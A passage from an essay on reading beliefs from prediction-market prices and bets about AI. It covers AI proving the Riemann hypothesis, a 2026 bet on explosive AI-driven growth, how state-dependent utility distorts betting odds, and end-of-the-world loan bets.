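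Both theories assume that people who disagree with a price will trade on it. One Manifold trader put the chance of OpenAI proving the hypothesis in 2026 below 1 in 100,000, but thought betting against it wasn't worth tying up play money for that long. A bet against an event priced at 3% costs 97 points and returns 100 if the event doesn't happen, a gain of about 3%. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere over the same months would not bet against an event priced below 1 − 1/1.04, or about 3.8%, however sure she was that it wouldn't happen.

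The problem is worse for markets that take longer to resolve. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* stood at 50% in February 2026. Someone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere needs a gain of 55% to wait nine years, so she would not bet against a price of 35% even if she were certain that no AI would succeed. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but some people also expect advanced AI to change the value of money by then.

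Contradictory prices can persist when few people trade. In the market on 129 conjectures, which had 24 traders, the price for AI solving one was 68% for before 2032 but 66% for before 2033. Anything that happens before 2032 also happens before 2033, so a trader could have bought the later date, sold the earlier one and made a certain profit of at least two points, though only in play money that no one can exchange for cash.

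Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That is a good record for events about as likely as not, but when the price is 3%, an error of up to four points means the true probability could be anywhere from 0% to 7%.

Metaculus avoids these problems because its forecasters buy nothing, but they have little reason to update old forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks that up-to-date forecasts would have averaged somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

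### The case against the numbers

Some critics think a probability for an unprecedented event is not worth measuring, however good the market. One of their arguments is the reference-class problem. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, Hájek thinks this problem affects every view of probability, not just the frequency view.

The estimated probability of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on the reference class. By 2026 the hypothesis had been open for 167 years. If we treat each year as a failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/169 probability, or 0.6%, of a proof in the next year. But by October 2026 the hypothesis was also one of the open problems that AI companies were working on, and OpenAI had just released 722 manuscripts on such problems in one day. That class suggests a far higher probability, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class is right.

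The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply this to forecasts of human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic: past data, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's judgment. Asteroid impacts have both data and theory behind them, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. Extinction by AI has neither, so a forecast of it rests on judgment. A forecaster's good record on elections is no more reason to trust her judgment about AI than to trust her prediction of an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they object to governments using numbers that no one can explain to justify imposing burdens on people.

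They add that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates small risks. Suppose F and G both always know the true probability, but G never reports a probability below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G under the quadratic scoring rule.

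*Not Even Wrong* objects that probabilities for an AI catastrophe can't be falsified. If someone gives a catastrophe a probability of 30%, her forecast allows for both outcomes, so neither would show that she was mistaken. A skilled forecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is informative only because she has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and about 17% of them happened. The essay says researchers should make claims that can be proven wrong, for example that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behavior.

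The economist and journalist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is more sympathetic to forecasting but points out that its successes are modest. On one index, perfect foresight scores 100, answering 50% to everything scores 50, and superforecasters average 68.9. He also thinks much of a forecast's value comes from producing it, because doing so makes people examine their assumptions together. Someone who only reads a price of 3% on a website gets none of that benefit.

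### What the critics leave standing

These objections are strongest for extinction, because no one could observe it and then score the forecasts. People can check whether an AI has passed a named test or proved a named conjecture by the deadline. *Not Even Wrong* itself praises researchers who bet early that larger models would keep improving, because those bets could have failed.

The reference-class problem arises even without numbers. A person who calls a proof "very unlikely" has also chosen how to classify it, and she has told us less than she would have with a number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that the difference between car accidents and AI is one of degree. The problem matters more to a government that wants to know what is true than to an observer measuring one person's belief. For the government's purpose, the critics are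 right that a probability of 0.03 needs a supporting argument.

Telling F and G apart would take a trillion forecasts partly because they answer different questions, and partly because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to help. If both answered the same questions and the observer looked only at events that F put below 1%, about a thousand events would be enough. Around five of them would happen, whereas G's answers would imply ten. Nobody has a thousand comparable AI events with a probability below 1%, but a forecasting site could collect that many rare events of other kinds.

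Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration, because the penalty has no limit if a forecaster gives 0 to something that then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, but she does best to report her average. If she thinks 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right figure, her average is 2.55%. This can look like exaggeration because it is about 25 times the low figure, but it is only about half the high one, and it is the probability at which she would bet.

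### What one surprise shows

Suppose that in April 2026 one forecaster had given a 3% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027, and another had given 30%. The proof was ten times as likely on the second forecast. An observer who had trusted the first forecaster four times as much as the second should now trust the second two and a half times as much as the first. That is a large change from a single event, but the first forecaster still has a better than one in four chance of being the one to trust.

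The observer should also ask why she is looking at this forecast. If 100 independent events each have a 3% probability, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If she hears only about one that happened, she will think badly of a forecaster who gave all 100 the correct probability.

The date of a forecast also matters, because a forecast of 3% seems defensible in April but much less so in late October, given what the forecaster could have known by then. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. OpenAI's manuscripts appeared on 6 October, including one on a weaker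 version of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind his proof begins with an OpenAI result from that day.

Being asked about an event can itself be evidence that it has happened. Mowshowitz reports that Claude gave the proof a 0.05% probability within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When Claude later reviewed its errors, it gave the most weight to having missed the possibility that the user was asking because a proof had already appeared. De Finetti's bettor faces the same risk whenever the person offering the bet may know more than she does.

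A surprise should change other forecasts too, but traders can overreact. Within about a week of the announcement, the real-money market price on someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. To justify a move from 5% to 50%, the evidence must be 19 times as likely if the problem will be resolved by then as if it won't. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Häggström reports the opposing suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may just have been easier than people thought. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied that other things people assume are hard, such as finding much more efficient AI algorithms, may then be easier too.

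### What many forecasts can show

A longer record is more informative. If someone makes 50 unrelated forecasts of 3%, about one or two of the events should happen on average. If her probabilities were right, six or more would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so six would be good evidence that her forecasts were too low.

The quadratic score makes it simple to compare her with a rival who says 30% about the same 50 events. Her penalty is 0.94 for each event that happens and 0.0009 for each that doesn't, while the rival's penalties are 0.49 and 0.09. The rival has the better total if more than 16.5% of the events happen, the midpoint of their forecasts. Scores on different questions are much harder to compare. Harford notes that the superforecasters who averaged 68.9 answered their questions in 2024, and that the adjustment for differences in difficulty becomes less reliable over time.

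Forecasts about AI are also related to each other. Todd lists many that were too low. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium difficulty until about 2054, and Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI mathematics would explain all three errors. If 50 forecasts depend on one such trend, six hits may be little more informative than one. Still, the errors are in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance across several years and several groups of forecasters.

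Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published the day before the Riemann announcement, describes three kinds of question on which even the best forecasters have little or no proven skill. One kind is conditional, such as how likely the threshold event is if governments restrict the training of large models. Another is causal, such as whether that restriction would make the event less likely. The answers can differ because governments may be more likely to act when models are improving quickly, so the event could be more probable given a restriction even if every restriction slows progress. No market can settle a causal question, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore studying causal questions with a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

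The third kind is AI progress. Alexander writes that methods that work in other fields seem to fail for AI, and that leading forecasters underestimate it every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of the year. Some experts he spoke to don't think there is anything special to explain.

Skill may not carry over in the other direction either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) observes that the best forecasters of AI's technical progress often just extended trends on a graph, and that their forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. A good record of predicting test scores is therefore a reasonable basis for trusting someone's forecast of the threshold event, but a poor one for trusting their forecast of how governments will respond.

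## A 2026 bet on explosive economic growth

In August 2026 five people staked a total of $300,000 on whether an AI-driven economic boom will come by the end of 2033. Such a boom could change how much a bettor needs money, and so how much her winnings are worth to her. Winnings from a bet on the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, are worth about the same to her whether or not someone proves it.

### The terms

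The parties published the terms of three separate bets, all at 1:4 odds, as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure up to one year before that quarter.

| Betting on the boom | Stake | Betting against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
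| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill is a philosopher, Moll an economist and Albanie an AI researcher. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later gave different sums and participants, but the published terms are the better source.

Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries from a recession. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and rose to 99 a year later, it would have grown 16% but would still be below its peak. The parties will also count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

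The bet ends as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an estimate for a quarter that qualifies. If none has qualified when the bureau publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034, the other side wins. The losers will adjust their payments for consumer price inflation since August 2026. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the winners must rely on the losers' honor and concern for their reputations.

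If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 in winnings to a charity that works on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk. If MacAskill loses, he will pay Moll $10,000.

### Where the 20% comes from

The terms list an "implied probability" of 20% for fast growth. This is the betting quotient, because the fast-growth side put up $60,000 of the $300,000. It may not match any bettor's degree of belief. Even if all five bettors value a dollar equally with and without fast growth, their bets show only that three of them think its probability is at least 20% and two think it is at most 20%.

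The dividing line is at 20% only if a dollar is worth the same in both cases. Let p be a person's degree of belief in the boom, and let m be the value to her of an extra dollar without the boom, divided by its value in the boom. For each dollar staked, the fast-growth side wins $4 in the boom and loses $1 without it. Measured in boom dollars, the expected gain is 4p and the expected loss is (1 − p)m, so she accepts if

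p / (1 − p) ≥ m/4.

Someone on the other side of the bet accepts if p / (1 − p) is at most m/4. The cutoff between the two sides is p = m / (m + 4), which is 20% when m is 1.

Suppose a bettor would be 1.5 times richer in the boom, and the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to the square of her wealth. Then m is 1.5², or 2.25, and the break-even probability is 36%, so she could give the boom a probability of 35% and still bet against it. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, m would be 1.5 and the break-even probability would be 27%. Adjusting the payments for inflation doesn't remove this effect, because it only preserves what the winnings will buy, and a person who can already buy much more has less use for them.

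The charity clause can move the line the other way. If a donor thinks a dollar for AI safety would do twice as much good in the boom as his own dollar would do without the boom, m is 0.50 and the line is at 11%. That seems plausible if explosive growth means that AI has become powerful and dangerous. But by then newly rich AI investors might have given these charities more than they can use, or the money might come too late to matter. In either case, m would be above 1. We can't tell from MacAskill's stake which he expects.

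Two people can therefore take opposite sides without disagreeing about growth. If both give the boom a 25% probability, the donor with an m of 0.50 will bet on it, and the person with an m of 2.25 will bet against it. The person betting against the boom could even think it more likely than the donor does, at 30% compared with 15%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet as a "genuine and important disagreement" and sides with Moll. The bettors probably do disagree, but the stakes alone don't prove it.

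### Who would be richer

An economic boom doesn't benefit everyone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. Annual GDP growth reaches 15% only in the extreme scenario, where labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

If output were 15% higher and labor's share had fallen that far, total wages would fall 14%, to 0.45 × 1.15 / 0.60 of their earlier level, and total income from capital would rise 58%. The table shows the dividing line for people whose incomes change by these percentages, again assuming that the value of a dollar falls with the square of a person's means.

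| Bettor | m | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| Donor who values safety funds twice as much in the boom | 0.50 | 11% |
| Person living on wages | 0.74 | 16% |
| Person who values a dollar equally in both cases | 1.00 | 20% |
| Person 1.5 times richer in the boom | 2.25 | 36% |
| Person living on income from capital | 2.50 | 38% |

When the bet pays out and whether the loser pays also matter, though less. The boom could end the bet in 2030, while the other side can't win before 2034. For someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, that delay lowers a line of 20% to 18%. If a fast-growth bettor thinks there is a one in ten chance the loser won't pay, her line rises from 20% to 22%.

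### Why more bets would not help

An observer might hope to find m by offering more bets at other odds. But a bettor's choices depend only on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of a dollar in it. These four people would make the same choices about any small bet on the boom:

| Belief in the boom | Value of a dollar in the boom | Value without it | Product in the boom | Product without it |
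|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general result. Suppose a person has a degree of belief μ(s) in each state s and a utility function u_s for that state. She values an act f at

Σ μ(s)·u_s(f(s)).

Now replace her beliefs with any other probabilities μ′ that are above zero in every state, and replace each u_s with

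u′_s = (μ(s) / μ′(s))·u_s.

The product of probability and utility is the same as before in every state, so the new pair predicts the same choices among all acts. This is why Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state.

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Savage replied that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested redefining the outcomes. This leads to impossible acts, which his theory already needed for outcomes such as a refreshing swim.

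*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of the husband's case. Suppose he gives the operation an even chance of success but would enjoy money half as much if his wife died. His choices obey all seven of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method puts his belief in success at two thirds. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would never bet on her dying, and the method would give her death a probability of zero. Similarly, someone who expected money to be useless after an AI boom would appear to think the boom impossible.

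Other cases are easier to detect. Suppose his wife's death would make him more cautious, so that his utility for money became the square root of the amount. With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death than on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she lives, but with a prize of $100, his preference reverses. This violates P4, so an observer could detect the problem by varying the prize. But Baccelli stresses that passing such tests doesn't show that a person values money equally in every state. If someone is willing to bet on an event, we can conclude only that they give it a probability above zero.

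### Attempts to separate belief from value

Either pair of beliefs and utilities predicts the same choices, so an economist who only wants to know what Moll will do may not need to know which pair is right. But Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that we often want an expert's belief for a decision of our own, as when an investor asks a real estate expert about house prices. A government planning for AI is in the same position as the investor.

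The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze proposed a solution in 1961 for events that a person can influence. His example was an archer, who can miss on purpose if he has bet on missing. Suppose the bettor whose products are 0.16 and 0.64 could make the boom more likely without effort or expense, and the products then became 0.20 and 0.55. The boom gains as much probability as the other state loses. The rise of 0.04 is that change in probability times the value of a dollar in the boom, and the fall of 0.09 is the same change times the value of a dollar without the boom, so m is 0.09 / 0.04, or 2.25. Baccelli points out that this method can't help with events the person has no control over. None of the five bettors can noticeably change US GDP.

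Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added preferences under an imaginary probability. For example, an observer could ask the bettor to suppose the boom has a probability of 0.50. If she would then find $225 in the boom as good as $100 without it, m is 2.25. The theory assumes that her imaginary preferences are consistent with her real ones. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) points out that the theory also depends on an arbitrary choice of imaginary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

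Karni and Schmeidler had already found a version that does, in 1981. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes their result. In their version, the person also ranks lotteries over complete outcomes, such as "a boom and $50", with stated chances for each. If her two sets of preferences agree within each state, her ranking of the lotteries reveals her utilities, and dividing those out of her ordinary choices leaves her probabilities. But she has to compare lotteries that give the boom different chances, such as 10% and 90%, and nobody could offer her that choice. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

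*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) describes an experimental design for people who maximize expected utility. According to Tsakas, the design assumes that utility has an upper limit in every state, and its results approach the person's actual belief only as the prizes grow without limit. The experimenter must therefore offer enormous or imaginary prizes.

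Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probability implied by a person's bets can depend on the currency of the prizes. Suppose GDP per person would be 1.5 times as high in the boom as without it, and a bettor is indifferent to risking $1 to win $4 if the boom happens. In dollars, the implied probability is 20%. But if we measure each payment as a share of average income, she wins only 2.67 units for each unit she risks, and the implied probability is 27%. Her choices don't show which of these units is worth the same to her with and without the boom. One remedy they considered is to let her compare a prize in one state with a prize in another, which assumes she can say how much money in the boom is as good as $100 without it.

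Tsakas's own method uses a second event that the person doesn't care about once she knows how the first turned out. In his example, a doctor predicts that a paralyzed man will recover, but there is a known 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The man's wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but if he does, she no longer cares whether the doctor was a charlatan.

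An observer could do the same with a forecast of the boom that has a 50% chance of being random. The bettor makes two bets on whether it was random. The parties call off the first unless the boom comes, and the second unless it doesn't. Suppose her prices are 0.375 for the first bet and 0.615 for the second. Each bet pays in only one state, so the value of a dollar in that state cancels out. If B is her probability for the boom after hearing the forecast, her two prices have to average out to the announced 50%:

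0.375B + 0.615(1 − B) = 0.50.

B is therefore about 0.48. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the boom if the forecast is random is 0.375 × 0.48 / 0.50, or 0.36. A random forecast gives no information about the boom, so 0.36 was also her probability before she heard the forecast.

This seems the most promising of these methods for a bet on AI, because it uses only real choices and doesn't require her to have any influence over the event. But it assumes she accepts the announced 50% and updates by Bayes' rule. It also magnifies small errors. If she had named 0.40 instead of 0.375, her calculated belief would be 0.43 instead of 0.36.

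### What the bettor already owns

A bettor's existing investments are a common reason for m to differ from 1. Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that such outside stakes distort the probabilities obtained from bets and scoring rules, unless the person's utility is proportional to money. Someone who owns shares in AI companies would probably be richer in the boom, so betting against it insures her in case it doesn't happen.

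In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan offered to bet against explosive growth and added, "I really hope I lose!" He would win only if explosive growth didn't happen, which is the outcome he likes less and one in which he may need the money more. His offer is therefore weaker evidence that he doubts explosive growth than the same offer from someone who expected to be equally well off either way.

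Trading can hide a belief completely. Suppose investors can buy or sell, for 20 cents, a security that pays $1 in the boom. An investor who thinks the boom likely will buy until an extra dollar in the boom is worth only 20 cents to her. An investor who thinks it unlikely will sell until that dollar is worth 20 cents to him too. Both are then indifferent to a small bet at 1:4 odds, even if her probability for the boom is 0.50 and his is 0.10. Her m is 4, and his is 0.44. AI shares are only a rough substitute for this security, but heavy trading in them would move a bettor's odds towards the market's and away from her own belief.

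An experimenter can remove stakes that the experiment creates. In *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), for example, the experimenter pays for either a choice or a stated belief, picked at random, to stop people hedging one with the other. But an experimenter can't remove the stakes a person already has through their job or share portfolio.

The observer can try to measure these stakes instead. In 1999, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni proposed first finding out what the person would receive in each state, then measuring her belief in the ordinary way. Tsakas objects that this method requires a lot of data and works only if such payments are the only reason the value of money varies between states. The method would correct for AI shares but not for a donor's view that safety research matters more in a boom.

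*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) designs payments for an expert who has a private stake and a private belief. In one example, a manager can either pay 0.5 regardless of demand, or pay 1 if demand is low and nothing if it is high. If she gives high demand a probability of 0.60, she expects to pay 0.40 under the second option. Choosing the second option shows that she thinks high demand is more likely than not, provided a unit of money is worth the same to her in both cases.

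### Choosing the stakes and asking for m

Small stakes nearly eliminate the distortion caused by the bet's effect on a person's wealth, but not the distortion caused by the boom's effect. Suppose a person would have $1 million with or without the boom, and the value of an extra dollar to him is inversely proportional to the square of his wealth. If he had to risk $200,000 to win $50,000, he would bet against the boom only if he gave it a probability of 16% or less. That threshold would rise to 19% if he risked $40,000 to win $10,000, and to almost exactly 20% if he risked a few dollars at the same odds. But if the boom would make him 1.5 times richer, the threshold would be 36% even for a one-dollar bet.

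A prize that the bettor values equally with or without a boom would also remove the effect of the boom, but such a prize is hard to find. Payment in lottery tickets doesn't help if the final prize is still money. Credit for a correct prediction, which Christiano and Yudkowsky staked, is better, though people may care more about who predicted a boom if they are living through one. A donation might work if the bettor can think of a cause that would be equally short of money in both cases.

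The remaining option is to ask for m directly. The observer could ask how many extra dollars in the boom would be as good as 100 extra dollars without it, telling the bettor to treat the two futures as equally likely. If her answer is $225, m is 2.25. For a bettor who is indifferent at a betting quotient q, her degree of belief is then

p = mq / (mq + 1 − q).

With q at 0.20 and m at 2.25, the formula gives a probability of 0.36. The formula also applies to the bettor who would pay 57 cents for a ticket on the threshold event because a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if a model passed. Her q is 0.57 and her m is 0.50, so her probability is 0.40.

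She has no financial incentive to estimate m accurately, and people may find it hard to imagine their finances in an economy that has never existed. If she can say only that m is between 1.5 and 3, her degree of belief is between 0.27 and 0.43. Reporting that wide range is more honest than reporting 20%, which assumes m is 1. The observer should ask for m before mentioning any odds, so that she can't choose a value to justify the side she wants to take.

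### What Moll says he believes

Moll's writing suggests that he is betting against the boom because he doubts it will happen, not just to insure himself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they say the uncertainty is enormous and they aren't making a forecast. The bet requires 15% growth by 2033, which Moll should think even less likely.

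Suppose "extremely unlikely" means 5%. If a dollar is worth the same to Moll in both cases, he would have accepted any odds up to 1:19, so his bet at 1:4 shows only a small part of his confidence. His expected gain is 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000 = $7,500. His stake alone is also consistent with a probability of 30% and an m of 2.25, but 30% is not "extremely unlikely".

Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, automation replaces labor with capital, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. But they argue that explosive growth would require five things in practice. AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. The extra output would need buyers and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not cause major economic damage, and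 AI would have to automate research and development so that technology improved explosively.

For all five to hold with a probability of 20%, each would need an average probability of about 72%, given that the earlier ones hold. That seems high for the rapid automation of a whole economy. But AI that can automate research would probably also speed up the rest of the economy, so the five are not independent. Listing ways for an event to fail also tends to make it seem less likely, as Tversky and Koehler found.

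Moll and Imas think the form of the question affects growth forecasts too. They expect most people to give lower growth rates if they first say how much richer the country will be in 15 years. Doubling in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while 16.6% a year would make the country ten times richer. They don't report a test of this, but it fits surveys of AI researchers, which have found that answers differ between question formats.

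Moll had publicly staked $40,000 less than four weeks before their article appeared, so he had a reason to argue for his side. The article also shows that a bet against 15% growth is weak evidence of someone's view of AI itself. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities and think these have already begun to explode. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as suggesting that AI could raise growth to 10% to 15% a year. Steady growth of 10% to just under 15% would be extraordinary, but Moll would still win.

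## Bets on the end of the world

The value of a dollar to a bettor can depend on what happens, as it would in an economic boom. Human extinction is the extreme case of this state-dependent utility, because nobody would be left to collect a bet or spend the winnings. A person who is nearly certain that humanity will die out by 2030 shouldn't pay one cent for a ticket that returns $100 if it does. She should also be happy to sell that ticket for one cent, since no buyer could claim the $100. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would make the same choices, so we can't infer what either person believes from an ordinary bet on extinction.

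### Payment in advance

The person who expects humanity to survive can get around this by paying first. The other side pays him back a larger sum if humanity survives, and otherwise has had some extra money to spend before the end.

Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

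Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made two such bets. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities, gave PauseAI €10,000 at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for US inflation and due in January 2028 (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). In April 2026 Colbourn accepted Yudkowsky's terms with larger sums. Caplan paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

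### The lowest probability that explains a bet

All three borrowers (counting Colbourn twice) agreed to repay double. Suppose a borrower gives extinction a probability of p and discounts the future at a real rate of r a year, meaning after inflation. For each dollar she receives now, she expects to repay 2(1 − p) dollars in T years, which is worth 2(1 − p)/(1 + r)^T to her today. She gains by accepting if this is no more than 1, so

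p ≥ 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

The 2017 bet runs for 13 years. At a discount rate of 3%, (1.03)^13 is 1.47, and half of that is 0.73, so Yudkowsky would need to give extinction a probability of at least 1 − 0.73, or 27%. The 2026 bet runs for only 3.70 years from Caplan's announcement on 21 April.

| Bet | Years | Lowest p at 3% | At 5% | At 10% | Discount rate at which p can be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
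| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13.0 | 27% | 6% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.67 | 44% | 40% | 29% | 20.8% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | 3.70 | 44% | 40% | 29% | 20.6% |

The last column is also the real interest rate that the borrower pays if the world survives. Two people who both think extinction is impossible could still make the 2017 bet if the borrower's discount rate is above 5.5% and the lender's is below it. Caplan himself described the bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky.

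The two later bets are better evidence of belief, because few people discount the future at 20% a year. But a borrower's discount rate also depends on what she can earn by investing the money. Colbourn wrote that he expected his high-risk investments to return more than 200% over the period if humanity survived. Anyone with that expectation would gain by borrowing on these terms even if she gave extinction a probability of zero.

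### Why not just take out a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The question is harder to answer for the later bets. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing 10,000 elsewhere and repaying about 15,000 four years later. Extinction would cancel that debt too, so a borrower should prefer the cheaper loan however likely she thinks extinction is.

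Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%. So his acceptance of a rate of about 20% partly reflects how few lenders he had.

Colbourn also had reasons to pay more than the market rate. He wanted to show publicly how serious he was about the risk, and he thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. One commenter objected that people who accept bad odds for publicity make all bets less informative. The odds do seem less informative for that reason, but the bet fits Colbourn's stated beliefs. He gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay, above the 40% he would need at a discount rate of 5%.

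Yudkowsky's acceptance is weaker evidence. He wrote in a comment on Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. He half-jokingly reasoned that betting Caplan the world would end might save it. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about when the world would end.

### Whether the borrower will repay

The lender has to judge the borrower as well as the risk of extinction. Grilo calculated that, at a discount rate of 5%, he needed to get back 60% of the promised sum. He trusted Colbourn enough to expect 90%, so he would have gained from the bet even if he had put the probability of extinction as high as 34%. His actual estimate was one in ten million a year, so we can infer very little about his confidence from the €10,000 he lent.

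Doubt about repayment also affects the borrower's side. Let h be the probability that she will repay if the world survives. The lowest p that explains her acceptance is then 1 − (1 + r)^T / (2h). When h is 0.60 and r is 5%, this is about zero for both of Colbourn's bets, so a borrower who sees a 40% chance that she will default would take the money without any fear of AI.

A sincere believer may also be a bad credit risk, because she has little reason to save for a repayment date that she doesn't expect to reach. The lender could ask for collateral, but if Colbourn had to lock away $500 until 2030 to receive $250, he would have $250 less to spend before the end than if he had refused the bet. He considered offering his rental house instead, which he could have kept using, but was told that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. In the end Grilo relied on Colbourn's reputation.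 The decision to accept such a bet therefore depends on patience, access to credit and trust as well as belief, and we can't separate these factors from a single acceptance.

### Caplan's argument about borrowing

Caplan writes that he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He argues that they obviously would do so if they took their own view seriously.

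How much they should borrow depends on how likely and how close they think the end is. Suppose a person will earn the same amount in each of the next two four-year periods, and that extinction, if it comes, will come between them. She isn't impatient, has no savings, and her utility for spending is logarithmic, as Bernoulli proposed. The table shows how much she should borrow now and repay in the second period.

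| Her probability of extinction | Loan at 3% real interest | Loan at 10% real interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20% | 2.4 months' income | Nothing |
| 40% | 9 months' income | 2.5 months' income |
| 90% | 34 months' income | 25 months' income |

Caplan is right about someone who is 90% sure that extinction will happen within four years, but most people who worry about extinction are far less sure of that. For someone who is 10% sure, the interest outweighs the chance of escaping the debt.

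Even someone confident that the end is near may have good reasons not to borrow. One commenter on Grilo's post pointed out that extra money helps only someone who spends it before the end. A person with savings can spend those first, and one who already buys everything she wants gains nothing from a loan. Others care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying the time left. Colbourn put his estimate at about 60%, but said that even at 90% he wouldn't run up debts he couldn't repay, because people grabbing short-term gains had created the danger. Not borrowing is therefore some evidence that a person doesn't assign a very high probability to the end, but only if that person has credit and would enjoy spending the money.

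### Interest rates as a market-wide test

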